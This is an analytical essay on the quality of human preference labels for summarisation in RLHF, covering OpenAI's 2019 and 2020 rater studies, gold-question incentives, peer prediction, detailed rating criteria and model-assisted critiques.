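Raters struggle with facts, but they can judge tone quite well when asked about it. Before trying summaries, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a particular style. Raters saw an excerpt and four continuations, and chose the most "positive and happy" one in one version of the task and the most "vividly descriptive" in another. In the first version, they were told to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, as well as the mood implied by events.

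After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices for each style, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's on 88% of excerpts for happiness and 86% for vividness. Using 20,000 choices made little difference. Raters also preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on scores from a classifier of positive product reviews, on 77% of excerpts, so the human choices contained information about mood that the classifier's scores did not.

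The result is more striking because these raters agreed with one another even less about happy continuations than about summaries. Their individual choices were noisy, but the noise averaged out and left something close to what the researchers had wanted. The model learned mood despite the raters' disagreement, which is a problem for the view that nuance disappears from labels because people disagree about it.

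The small number of choices is weaker evidence about raters than it seems. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models learned to recognise positive and negative text from very few examples. GPT-2 probably had a good internal measure of mood already, so the raters only had to show which mood to aim for. It may have had no similar measure of summary quality.

Raters may also have judged tone by surface signs. In one printed example, three people walk up to a constable at a police station. None of the starting model's three continuations includes a smile, but all three of the trained model's do. A rater in a hurry could choose the happiest continuation by looking for smiles, just as they could choose a summary by looking for copied sentences.

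The larger difference is that happiness is a property of the continuation, whereas faithfulness to a source's tone is a relation between two texts. Suppose we could place every text on a scale from −5 (gloomy) to +5 (cheerful). Let $t(x)$ be the tone of the source and $t(y)$ the tone of a summary. Raters in the style task looked for the largest $t(y)$. A rater who wants a summary with the right tone needs the smallest

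$$|t(y) - t(x)|$$

If the source's tone is −3 and two summaries are at −2 and +4, the style task's rule picks the second summary, but the first is much more faithful. To recognize this, the rater has to read the source and judge how gloomy it is, which gives $t(x)$. Raters could read everything in the style task quickly because the excerpts were at most 64 tokens long and the continuations about 24. The sources in the 2019 summary task were up to 500 tokens long.

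A single scale for tone is also too simple for many sources. A lukewarm summary of the Reddit post about a television series might match the post's average tone but misrepresent both of the writer's opinions.

The style tasks therefore show that raters can give a useful signal about how a text sounds. They did not test whether raters can tell when a summary sounds different from its source.

### Frankenstein without the moral

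Logan Zoellner, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, criticized a summary of *Frankenstein* by one of OpenAI's models. The summary lists plot events such as the stranger's studies, the creature, the murders and the chase. Zoellner called it "extremely accurate" but "not what the book is about", because it leaves out the moral about an overeager scientist meddling with forces beyond his control.

The summary isn't accurate, though. It begins, "A stranger is rescued from a drifting sledge by Mary Shelley." Shelley wrote the novel, and an explorer called Robert Walton takes the stranger aboard his ship. The summary also never explains that the stranger is the Victor who appears later.

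The summary fails on both facts and message, but a reader who was looking for its faults noticed only the missing message. We would expect the reverse if facts were always easier to check. Zoellner evidently knew the story and could compare its message with the summary from memory. A rater who hadn't read the book could have caught the mistake about Shelley by looking at the cover, but would have had to read the whole novel to check the message.

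The forum comment shows that the time needed to judge a property depends on who is judging, and that people can miss an error they could have checked instantly. But it is only one anecdote, and Zoellner wasn't being paid to look for errors.

### Do raters reward whatever is cheapest to check?

One hypothesis that would reconcile most of these findings is that raters have no fixed preference for facts over tone, and reward whichever property is easiest to check in a given task. When a summary copies a short source, its wording is easy to check, so raters would favor copies. When the source is long and the summary paraphrases it, facts are hard to check, so raters would fall back on fluency or confidence, which they can judge without opening the source. In both cases they would give less weight to faithfulness to the source's message, because it is never easy to judge.

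This would also explain why raters who hurry for different reasons behave alike. Raters with an incentive to finish quickly look for checks that take little time, and so do raters who are paid to be right but have a three-minute limit.

The table sorts the evidence by source length, by whether the summary copies or paraphrases, and by whether judging the summary takes special knowledge. A source counts as short if it is no longer than a news article.

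| Source and summary | No special knowledge needed | Special knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short source, copied | Raters often favoured copies in the 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, and slightly favoured copied wording in 2020 | No evidence |
| Short source, paraphrased | Raters missed errors, reported false ones or disagreed in the studies by Hosking and colleagues, Zhang, Feng and Zhou, Schmidtová and colleagues and Shaib and colleagues | No evidence |
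| Long source, copied | Indirect: selective quotations misled some judges of answers in the study by Wen and colleagues | No evidence |
| Long source, paraphrased | Indirect: judges of answers did little better than guessing in the same study | Specialists agreed closely about errors in summaries of novels |

The evidence in the last cell comes from *LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well language models detect hallucinations in summaries of novels. Its annotators, all specialists in Chinese language and literature, judged whether each summary contained a hallucination, identified the sentence and explained what was wrong. Their agreement ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for several other types, including errors about numbers and causes. These figures are far higher than the proofreaders' figures for news articles, even though a novel takes much longer to read.

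Raters can therefore produce good factual labels even when the source is long. The specialists' knowledge may have made checking easier, or having to explain each error may have forced them to check despite the effort. It isn't clear that the task needed their expertise, and nobody gave the same summaries to ordinary raters for comparison.

Giving raters the evidence they need should also reduce the effort of checking facts, and it seems to help. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked answers from 17 models using the verified answer and supporting evidence. Their agreement was at least 0.94 for every model. They were checking answers to questions, not summaries, but the result shows that people can label hallucinations very consistently once someone else has found the evidence.

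A third case of high agreement, from the Persian-language test *PerHalluEval* (2025), is less informative than it looks. Three people checked each of 4,000 summaries and agreed at 0.91. But the researchers had built the summaries to contain hallucinations, and a majority of annotators found hallucinations in 3,917 of them. Someone who marked every summary as containing a hallucination, without reading any, would have agreed with the majority 98% of the time.

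The hypothesis does not easily explain errors that are easy to check but widely missed. Recognizing that a hotel in Dubai has no view of the Hudson River requires no reading, yet most workers in the hotel study failed the checks. Mary Shelley's appearance in the rescue scene is a similar case. Perhaps raters judge whatever catches their attention, which is often but not always easy to check. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes a similar suggestion about responses with both strengths and weaknesses.

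Separating the effect of checking effort from the effect of prominence would take an experiment. Researchers could put the same factual error in the first sentence of some summaries and the last sentence of others, keeping the time needed to verify it the same. If raters caught it more often in the first sentence, prominence would matter as well as effort. Researchers could also highlight the relevant passage in the source, which would make checking easier without changing the summary.

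The argument also becomes circular if we conclude that copying was easy to check just because raters rewarded it, since then no result could disprove the hypothesis. To test it fairly, researchers would first have to measure how easy each property is to check, by asking people to judge one property at a time and recording how long they took and how often they were right. None of the studies in the table did this.

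Every result in the table concerns facts or wording, and none measures whether raters notice when a summary changes its source's tone or emphasis. The hotel study comes closest, because workers could mark information as misleading if the highlight had taken it out of context. They did so in 19% of highlights, but about half of all their marks were mistaken. Judging faithfulness to tone probably takes a long time, since it requires reading the source, but none of these studies timed it.

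## Whether other pay, monitoring or raters would change the labels

If raters favour copies because copies are quick to check, then raters working on different terms should choose differently between the same two summaries. A direct test would be to give the same comparisons to two randomly chosen groups, paying one per comparison and the other by the hour, with everything else kept the same. OpenAI came closest to this when it rebuilt its labelling process between 2019 and 2020, but it also changed nearly everything else.

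### How Scale checked its freelancers in 2019

Scale AI tested the freelancers it used in 2019 with the gold questions on which its trusted raters had agreed. It adjusted the number of gold questions each freelancer got according to how reliable they seemed, and threw away the labels of those who did badly.

All the gold questions used summaries from the starting model. At first they looked like the real comparisons, but Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that people could tell the two apart once the policy had changed. The final policy's summaries were mostly copies, and the starting model's were not. A freelancer who noticed this could have worked carefully on the varied summaries and hurried through the copies. There is no evidence that anyone did, but the gold questions still tested even honest freelancers on a different kind of comparison from the one they were labelling.

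The researchers required the same fast turnaround even for experiments that could have waited, and often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. They decided to collect future labels in batches, which would leave time to check the raters first.

### The terms of work in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. They paid new raters for their training and kept only those who met a minimum standard for both speed and agreement with the researchers.

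Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what they thought each one meant, without having seen the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss. It also required them to read the summaries, but not the post. They then recorded their choice on a nine-point confidence scale.

Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show raters the cases where they had disagreed. Raters could discuss hard cases with each other in a chat room, or with the researchers in office hours and video calls. The researchers fired the lowest performers.

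The raters' hourly wage differed from the flat wage of the multitask model because they could lose the job by being too slow or by disagreeing too often with the researchers. They therefore still had some reason to hurry and a strong reason to learn what the researchers liked. The second incentive probably helped nuance, because the researchers' instructions put the essence of the post first. But raters may also have learned to imitate the researchers' tastes, and the agreement rates would be the same either way.

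Raters agreed with researchers far more in 2020 than in 2019, but we can't attribute this to the wage. OpenAI's accounts of the 2019 experiment don't give the freelancers' pay, so it isn't certain that the form of payment changed. OpenAI also introduced the training, feedback, instructions and batches at the same time. The raters may also have been different kinds of people. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey in 2020, 85% had a university degree, and there is no comparable figure for 2019.

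The behaviour of the 2020 models is even weaker evidence about pay. Stiennon and colleagues note that they used much larger models than the 2019 team and changed the training algorithm. They also started their policies from a supervised model. A 2019 policy that started this way copied far less than that year's main policy, even though the raters worked on the 2019 terms.

### Dropping the weakest raters

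Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out raters who agreed less with others, but this did not improve the reward model. It should have if a few careless people had been spoiling the labels. Removing labels that raters gave with low confidence made the model worse.

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes. Pooling labels strengthens the signal in proportion to their number, while the noise grows with the square root of that number. If the pool agrees with the researchers at rate $a$, adding a few labels from a weaker rater with agreement rate $a_w$ helps when

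$$2a_w - 1 > \tfrac{1}{2}(2a - 1)$$

The average agreement rate in 2020 was 73%, which puts the break-even point at 61.5%. Even the least proficient raters agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, so their labels were still worth having.

Removing individual raters would neither fix nor reveal a habit that all the raters shared. The researchers appear to have measured the reward model's accuracy by how well it predicted other labels from the same workforce, so a shared habit would be present in both the training labels and the test labels. The result is evidence against blaming a few bad raters, but most of the workforce could still have been saving effort in the same way.

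### Raters who aim for the pass mark

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a developer who can't see how hard a rater is working. In one version, the rater treats each comparison carefully with probability $\theta$ and otherwise picks at random. The developer estimates $\theta$ from the rater's answers to $n$ gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate exceeds a pass mark $\tau$. The rater knows this and chooses the level of effort that best balances the chance of a bonus against the work involved.

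Adding gold questions makes the test more accurate, so a rater can safely aim closer to the pass mark. This undoes most of the reduction in the rater's chance of failing through bad luck. If the rater's effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, that chance would fall exponentially as the developer added gold questions.

The mathematics is simplest when each gold question gives a normally distributed score with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1. If the bonus is $W_b$, a little more effort raises the expected bonus at the rate

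$$W_b\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\; e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2}$$

The rater works harder until this equals the cost of a little more effort, $c$. Solving for the margin above the pass mark gives

$$\theta - \tau = \sqrt{\frac{\log n + 2\log\!\big(W_b/(c\sqrt{2\pi})\big)}{n}}$$

Suppose the bonus makes the second logarithm zero. With 25 gold questions, the rater aims 0.36 above the pass mark and fails 3.6% of the time. With 100 questions, the rater aims 0.21 above it and fails 1.6% of the time. A rater who kept the 0.36 margin would fail the longer test about once in 6,000 attempts.

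In general, the failure rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, as does the gap between what the developer gets and what it would get if it could see effort directly. The gap shrinks faster if the developer drops the pass mark and pays in proportion to the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, prove that it then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and that no other form of contract shrinks it faster.

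The first of these papers also sets two requirements for gold questions. Their answers must be nearly certain, because if careful people split evenly on a question, a rater's answer can't show whether the rater was careful. They must also look like the rest of the work, or raters will save their effort for the gold questions. The 2019 gold questions stopped meeting the second requirement once the policy began to copy.

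Liu and colleagues had 90 people on Prolific judge which of two chatbot responses was safer, for nine pairs. Each person could earn a bonus of half the base pay by getting two gold questions right. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like ordinary questions. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select.

| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven: passed | Accuracy on the other seven: failed |
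|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from weak ones slightly better, by 11 percentage points instead of 7. With seven questions each, the difference is about a quarter of a question, and the sample was small. The researchers suggest that these questions may also have made people more careful, but the experiment had no group without a bonus for comparison. All nine questions had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how to monitor raters on closer calls.

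### Gold questions about nuance

Liu and colleagues used a reward model to find suitable gold questions automatically, choosing the comparisons where the model's confidence was highest. They tested this on six preference datasets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons. Among the 10% of comparisons with the highest confidence, the model's preference matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time in most datasets.

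Choosing questions the reward model is certain about probably favours questions about facts. A summary that gets a name wrong is clearly worse than one that gets it right, but it is seldom as obvious which of two summaries has the better emphasis. The reward model may also have learned its certainty from biased raters. If they always preferred copies to paraphrases, the model will be most confident when comparing the two, and the developer will end up paying a bonus for choosing copies. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could check the shortlist. The experts might remove bad questions, but they wouldn't see the comparisons about nuance that were left off it.

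Checking raters against an expert has a similar weakness. *How Humans Help LLMs* models a careful rater's choice as a random draw from the views of the whole population. If 60% of careful people prefer one summary, two careful people agree only 52% of the time, while someone tossing a coin would agree with a careful person 50% of the time. Separating the careful rater from the coin-tosser by two standard errors would take about 2,500 checks. If 95% of careful people prefer one summary, two of them agree 90.5% of the time, and about six checks are enough.

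The paper's alternative is to check whether raters are consistent with themselves, which allows honest people to have different tastes. But a rater who always picks the summary copied from the source would pass this check, and it might wrongly flag an honest rater who is torn between accuracy and emphasis.

Developers could instead write gold questions that test nuance. Suppose there are 20 factual gold questions with a pass mark of 15, and a rater who always chooses the copy matches the answer key 80% of the time. That rater scores 16 on average and passes about 80% of the time. If half the questions test nuance instead, and always choosing the copy does no better than chance on those, the average score drops to 13 and the pass rate to 23%.

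The drawback is that careful raters will also fail more often, and how often depends on how much they share the developer's view of nuance. The table assumes they get 90% of factual questions right.

| Rater | Pass rate, 20 factual questions | Pass rate, 10 factual and 10 on nuance |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the copy | 80% | 23% |
| Careful, matches the key on 75% of nuance questions | 99% | 88% |
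| Careful, matches the key on 60% of nuance questions | 99% | 62% |

Losing 12% of careful raters might be acceptable, but losing 38% would be much harder to accept, and those who remained would be the ones who happened to agree with the developer. Nuance questions therefore need answers that careful people can recognise. To find such questions, the developer could have several people judge a comparison and discuss it, then keep it only if they all reach the same answer for reasons they can state. OpenAI's researchers nearly always agreed on the cases they had discussed, so such questions should exist.

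### Paying for better work

Experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, have had mixed results on whether money improves quality. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, review several in which higher pay did not improve the work, though in one it led people to do more tasks. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, the size of a bonus for good work made no difference by itself, but people worked harder if the bonus rose from one task to the next and less hard if it fell.

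Ho and colleagues ran their own experiments to find out when a bonus helps. In the first, 1,000 people proofread an article with 20 spelling mistakes added by the researchers. Everyone earned $0.50. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and they found 1.3 more mistakes on average than people with no bonus. People who got the extra dollar unconditionally did equally well, but they cost $1.50 each instead of an average of $0.97.

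Surprisingly, an unconditional payment worked as well as a bonus. The researchers think people feared rejection, since a Mechanical Turk worker whose work is rejected loses the payment and some reputation, and took more care when they had more to lose. To test this, they guaranteed some workers their pay if they found at least one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than similar workers without it. OpenAI's hourly wage in 2020 may have worked the same way, because raters knew they could lose it.

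A bonus also helped people spot differences between pictures, but it did not significantly improve their transcription of handwriting or heavily accented speech. The handwriting was easy, and workers without a bonus already got 95% of the words right. The speech was hard, and they got only 75% right, but it seems they were already doing as well as they could. People who took longer did better at proofreading and picture-spotting, but not at the two transcription tasks. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend running a pilot at fixed pay before offering a bonus, to see whether people who take longer do better work.

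No one appears to have run such a pilot on nuance in summaries. It would need comparisons whose right answers are already known, some about facts and some about the overall message. If slower raters did better on both, a bonus for overall quality might improve both. If they did better only on facts, the same bonus would mostly pay for more fact-checking. That could happen if raters can find an error by looking but can't tell which emphasis is right. The pilot would have to compare raters on the same items, because hard comparisons take longer and produce more mistakes.

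Employers can also base pay on how long careful reading should take. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.05 per text plus $0.17 for each expected minute of reading. An expert who needed 96 seconds for each abstract would have earned $11.36 an hour. This is fairer to people who get long texts, but it is still a piece rate, so someone who finished each abstract in 20 seconds would have earned about $55 an hour.

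### Paying raters for matching each other

When there is no answer key, an employer can pay raters according to how their answers relate to other people's, a method called *peer prediction*. Ho and colleagues used a crude form of this by tying the bonus to the mistakes that other workers had found. That was safe for spelling, because a mistake that several people have found is very probably real. With summaries, raters might agree because they are all taking the same shortcut.

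The simplest scheme pays raters whenever their choice matches another rater's, so they can all earn the full amount by always choosing the summary on the left. A common fix is to subtract the rate at which two raters match on unrelated comparisons. Raters who always choose the left summary then earn nothing, because they match as often on unrelated comparisons as on the same one.

This scheme can still pay raters more for using the copy rule than for judging carefully, because the rule is easier to agree on. Suppose each pair contains one copied summary, placed on the left or right at random, and a perfect record is worth $1 per comparison before the deduction for agreement on unrelated comparisons. Raters who all pick the copy always agree on the same comparison and agree half the time on unrelated ones, so they earn $0.50 per comparison. Careful raters who agree 72% of the time, as OpenAI's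 did in 2020, earn $0.22.

A single rater can't profit from the shortcut while the others read carefully. If careful raters choose the copy 58% of the time, someone who always picks it will match them 58% of the time and earn $0.08. But a lone careful reader among people who always pick copies would also earn $0.08. Raters therefore have reason to do what they expect everyone else to do, and if hurried raters make the shortcut the norm, peer prediction will help keep it in place.

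*Bayesian Truth Serum* is better protected against this. Raters give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. The scheme pays them partly for accurate predictions and partly for choosing answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% choose the summary with the better message, and raters had predicted 20%, that choice scores log(30/20), or 0.41, while the copy scores log(70/80), or −0.13. The careful minority does better because the majority underestimated how many people would read closely. If the raters had predicted 40%, the careful minority would have scored −0.29.

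Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, compared Bayesian Truth Serum with other ways of improving labels. They collected 68,000 judgements on Mechanical Turk for four tasks, including estimating the number of people in a picture, rating a tweet's sentiment and judging its credibility. Screening workers for the relevant abilities and training them with examples produced more accurate labels than Bayesian Truth Serum did.

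Sentiment and credibility are closer to nuance than most of what people label on Mechanical Turk, so the result is encouraging for the kind of training OpenAI gave its raters in 2020. But tweets are short, and workers didn't have to compare one text with another. Mitra and colleagues also measured accuracy against an existing answer key, which for sentiment came from an earlier dataset of ratings, so training may have helped partly by teaching workers the conventions behind the key.

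### Experts and crowds

Hiring more expert raters might change the labels, since the academics in *SummEval* judged summaries quite differently from crowd workers. But experts don't always agree with each other, even about errors. The literature specialists who checked summaries of novels agreed closely, while the professional proofreaders often did not.

The specialists also had to explain each error, and crowd workers might do better too if they had to defend their answers. OpenAI later used something like this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), where a second rater often gave detailed feedback on the first rater's work and the first could reply. This takes more labour per label, but a rater who expects a colleague to read their work has a reason to be careful even about things that gold questions can't test.

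OpenAI also hired contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answered questions by searching the web. Most of them had at least an undergraduate degree, and the researchers checked their work by hand during a paid trial of a few hours. The contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time, almost the same rates as for the 2020 summaries. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but agreement was still far from 100% despite the careful selection.

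A drawback of relying on a few trusted people is that one rater's preference for long or solemn summaries can affect a large part of the reward model's training data. Among thousands of raters, that preference would hardly matter. In *WebGPT*, five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data, or roughly a tenth each.

### AI raters, and raters who use AI

An AI rater could help test the effort explanation, because it doesn't lose pay by reading to the end of a post. Researchers could give one the 2019 comparisons with their original instructions. If it also preferred copied text to the references on almost every Reddit post, saving effort would seem less likely to be the main cause. But the test would be valid only if the AI rater had not learned to favor copies from human preference labels, and most current chatbots have had some training on such labels.

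In *Averaging Bias*, models caught unsupported sentences that people had let pass, so AI raters may well be better than people at noticing factual errors. There is less reason to trust them on tone, because the reward models in *One Bias After Another* marked down expressions of uncertainty, which a faithful summary sometimes has to include. Replacing people with such models could make the labels more accurate about facts but little better, or even worse, on nuance. This is a guess from separate studies, neither of which had people and AI models judge the same summaries for both facts and tone.

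Human labels are also becoming harder to tell from AI ones. Liu and colleagues describe their six collections as human preference datasets, but according to their appendix, GPT-4 rated the responses in one of them, UltraFeedback. A reward model that predicts those labels well has learned to match GPT-4's ratings.

Some raters secretly use a chatbot, as some of OpenAI's contractors did before losing their jobs. The usual checks are badly suited to catching them. If a chatbot is as good as Liu and colleagues' reward model at the comparisons with the most certain answers, it will get about 90% of the gold questions right. With 20 such questions and a pass mark of 15, a rater who pastes in its answers will pass 99% of the time, as often as the careful raters in the table. The rater may also pass a self-consistency check if the chatbot gives the same answer twice.

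Peer prediction could even reward raters for consulting a chatbot, because those who use the same one will usually match. Suppose raters normally agree 72% of the time, and 30% of them start using one chatbot, which always gives them the same answer and agrees with everyone else at the usual rate. Both raters will be using it in 9% of pairs, which raises overall agreement to about 74.5%. A developer who tracks quality by agreement would think the labels had improved slightly.

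## Whether more detailed criteria bring nuance into the labels

The 2019 instructions listed no fault that a copied sentence could have. If that is why raters chose copies, better questions should improve the labels even if pay and staff stay the same. Researchers have since tried many ways of asking, most of which replace one hard judgement with several easier ones. Whether this brings nuance into the labels depends on which judgements become easier.

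### What OpenAI asked for in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues told raters that a good summary of a Reddit post has the essence of the original and tries to accomplish the same purpose. They listed six qualities, giving more weight to those near the top: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Purpose and style are parts of nuance that the 2019 instructions left out, but style comes last, and degree of certainty isn't on the list.

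Raters used this list for the comparisons that trained the reward model. To evaluate the finished models, raters scored summaries on four separate scales from 1 to 7.

| Scale | What raters judged | Rules that affect nuance |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Is the summary easy to understand on its own? | None |
| Accuracy | Do its facts match the post? | At most 5 if it adds anything, however small; 7 only if it has no misleading implications |
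| Coverage | Does it include the important information? | It should also match the post's purpose, such as asking for advice |
| Overall quality | How well does it represent the post? | Raters may count qualities that the other scales leave out |

The misleading copy about the Mill Lane library could score higher on accuracy than the fairer rewrite. The copy adds nothing to the report, so it could score 6, losing a point for implying that the library will close. A strict rater would give the rewrite no more than 5 because it draws its own conclusion. The rewrite would score higher on coverage, since the copy omits all the good news. None of the scales measures tone, so a rater who noticed a problem with a summary's tone would have to lower its score for coverage or overall quality.

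The policy trained on comparisons did better than the supervised models on every scale, with its largest gain in coverage. The larger version got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the human-written references. These scores can't show what the list contributed, because so much else was different from 2019.

One of their printed examples shows how summaries of the same post can differ in tone. A 20-year-old man writes that he is "really nervous and excited" about a first date at the beach. In the reference summary he is "terrified", while the supervised model's summary leaves out his feelings. The policy trained on comparisons wrote that he is "a bit nervous and excited", which is closest to the post, though slightly too calm. The researchers chose this post because it was short, so it doesn't show how often the policy got the tone right.

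### Reading the summary before the source

The 2020 raters wrote notes about each summary before seeing the post, which could make a misleading message much easier to notice. A rater who read the copied library summary might write "the library will probably close", then see that the end of the report contradicts this note. Without the note, the rater would probably find both copied sentences in the report and move on.

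Stiennon and colleagues didn't publish a comparison of labels with and without these notes. Writing them also takes time, because every comparison needs two.

Raters may form a first impression of a summary without the source and keep it after reading the source. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers score summaries that 12 models wrote of 100 news articles. In one condition, the workers saw only the summary and imagined that it came from a longer article. In another, they had the article and scored how well the summary captured its key points. The models' average scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.93, so having the article hardly changed which models did well. Longer summaries also tended to score higher in both conditions.

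The researchers then looked at four workers who had each scored about 20 examples. A worker's scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with the same worker's scores without it, but at only 0.19 with other workers' scores for the same task. Four people are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that raters asked to judge faithfulness to an article may mostly be reporting their own taste in summaries.

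Stiennon and colleagues' raters wrote down what a summary meant rather than how good it was. This may have given them less of an opinion to defend later, but nobody seems to have tested that.

### Six yes-or-no questions

*SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of 96,000 rated summaries in six languages from researchers at Google, also controls what raters see and when. Before seeing the article, raters judged whether the summary was comprehensible, free of repetition and grammatical. They then saw the article and judged whether it supported everything in the summary, whether the summary captured its main ideas, and whether the summary was concise. They answered each question with yes, no or unsure. Hiding the article at first lets raters answer the first three questions with little effort and keeps them from using it to make sense of a muddled summary.

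The raters were full-time employees. Each practised on 20 to 30 summaries with known answers, and those who did badly received feedback and tried again. For part of the collection, several raters judged the same summary. The last column below corrects for chance.

| Question | Article visible | Raters agreed | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | No | 93% | 0.49 |
| Free of repetition | No | 97% | 0.87 |
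| Grammatical | No | 89% | 0.35 |
| Supported by the article | Yes | 73% | 0.47 |
| Captures the main ideas | Yes | 68% | 0.40 |
| Concise | Yes | 72% | 0.41 |

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference when nearly every answer is yes, because two raters would then usually agree by luck. After the correction, raters agreed about main ideas almost as well as about factual support. Agreement was not high on either, but the gap is much smaller than we would expect if raters saw the facts the same way and each had their own opinion of the main ideas.

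Separate questions also make the drawbacks of copying visible. When Google's PaLM model was given a single example to follow, it often copied from the article. In 14% of its summaries, the first fifth exactly matched the article's opening. It copied much less after further training on summaries.

| Summaries by | Supported by the article | Captures the main ideas |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, one example | 71% | 57% |
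| PaLM, further training | 69% | 71% |
| People (the references) | 54% | 68% |

The version that copied did slightly better on support and much worse on main ideas. A single choice between summaries would have hidden this contrast. Some of the gap on main ideas may come from summaries that raters couldn't understand, which were 12% of the copying version's output and 2% of the other's.

Checking whether a summary includes the "main ideas" is still only a coarse test of nuance. A summary could include an article's main ideas but change its tone from worried to cheerful, and a rater could still truthfully answer yes to all six questions.

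### Ticking off facts

Liu and colleagues asked raters to make much smaller judgements. They broke each reference summary into *atomic content units*, which are single facts such as "Oscar is Brazilian", and crowd workers marked whether each fact appeared in a model's summary. The workers only had to look for one short statement in another short text, and never had to read the article.

Agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.75. When workers from the same pool scored whole summaries from 1 to 5, it was between 0.22 and 0.35, depending on what they compared the summary with. Using lists of facts saves raters time, but the researchers had to write the lists themselves. This took two to five minutes per reference summary and about 150 hours in all, though they could reuse each list for every model.

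The facts come from the reference, so a poor reference produces a poor list. Across the 12 models, scores from the fact lists had almost no correlation with scores from workers who had read the article (−0.09). This doesn't show which scores were better, because the workers' scores depended strongly on length and first impressions.

A list of facts drawn from a reference summary can leave out nuance, as an example about a football match shows. The reference covers a collision between the Chelsea player Oscar and Arsenal's goalkeeper, for which Chelsea got no penalty. A summary by the model BRIO contained 77% of the listed facts, and one by GPT-3 contained 33%. But GPT-3's summary reported that television pundits thought the referee should have penalised the collision. The reference omits this opinion, so workers using the list could not give credit for it. Workers who had the article gave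 GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33.

*QAPyramid* (2024) objects that nobody has defined such units systematically, so their content and size vary with the person who writes them. Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition may be impossible, but argue that the comparison is fair because every model is scored against the same list. This argument covers differences in how finely people split sentences, but not the omission of tone, because if the list leaves tone out, a summary that gets it right has no advantage over one that gets it wrong.

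A good list could still catch the worst copies. The library report contains four facts: the possible closure, the need for a roof, the lower cost and the councillors' support. The copied summary has only two of them. But a list can't distinguish a summary that gives the four facts their proper weight from one that mentions the good news in passing.

### Marking the faulty words

Raters can mark what is wrong instead of looking for facts from a list. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), workers marked errors in a model's answers to questions about a set of passages. They highlighted words that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and words that were false or that the passages didn't support. Missing information can't be highlighted in an answer, so workers marked the whole answer as incomplete and highlighted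 the sentences in the passages that the answer should have used.

That last step would suit the copied library summary. A rater couldn't highlight anything in the summary, since both its sentences are correct, but could highlight the end of the report.

Workers rarely highlighted exactly the same words. They agreed much more often about whether a part of a sentence was irrelevant (83%), whether a sentence had a factual error (92%) and whether an answer was complete (85%). They marked three quarters of answers as incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. On a scale corrected for chance, the 85% becomes

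$$\frac{0.85 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} = 0.60$$

The same workers also compared whole answers. Each question took them about six minutes and earned them $1.65, whether they marked errors in one answer or compared four. Marking can cost far more. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) cites a project that spent over $30,000 on detailed human feedback for 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each.

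Wu and colleagues trained one reward model on the completeness labels and another on the overall preferences. The completeness model predicted people's labels correctly 71% of the time and the preference model only 57%, when guessing would score 50%. This fits the idea that a narrow question gives a cleaner signal, although the two models were predicting different things.

The resulting policies differed less. On 30.5% of 200 test questions, workers thought the policy trained on marked errors was better overall. They thought it was worse on 24.5% and tied on the rest. A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in four. On completeness alone, the policy won 19.5% of comparisons and lost 9.5%, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

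### Asking for a critique

A written criticism can describe any fault, including one that the rating form leaves out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to write criticisms of summaries that focused on one aspect of a text. In one example, a story about a quiet king who does every job himself ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." A summary of the setting describes a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Nothing in the summary contradicts the story, but someone who read only the summary would misunderstand what kind of story it was.

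Raters who saw the models' criticisms reported about 50% more flaws than raters working alone. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries written to mislead. A model can therefore make a flaw easier to check, because the rater only has to confirm it.

The help may also have narrowed what raters looked for. For every 10 flaws that unaided raters found, raters with help reported about 15, of which about 10 came straight from the model and five were their own. If a model seldom criticises tone, raters who use it may notice tone less often than they would unaided. This is a guess, because Saunders and colleagues' headline figures don't separate faults of tone from other faults.

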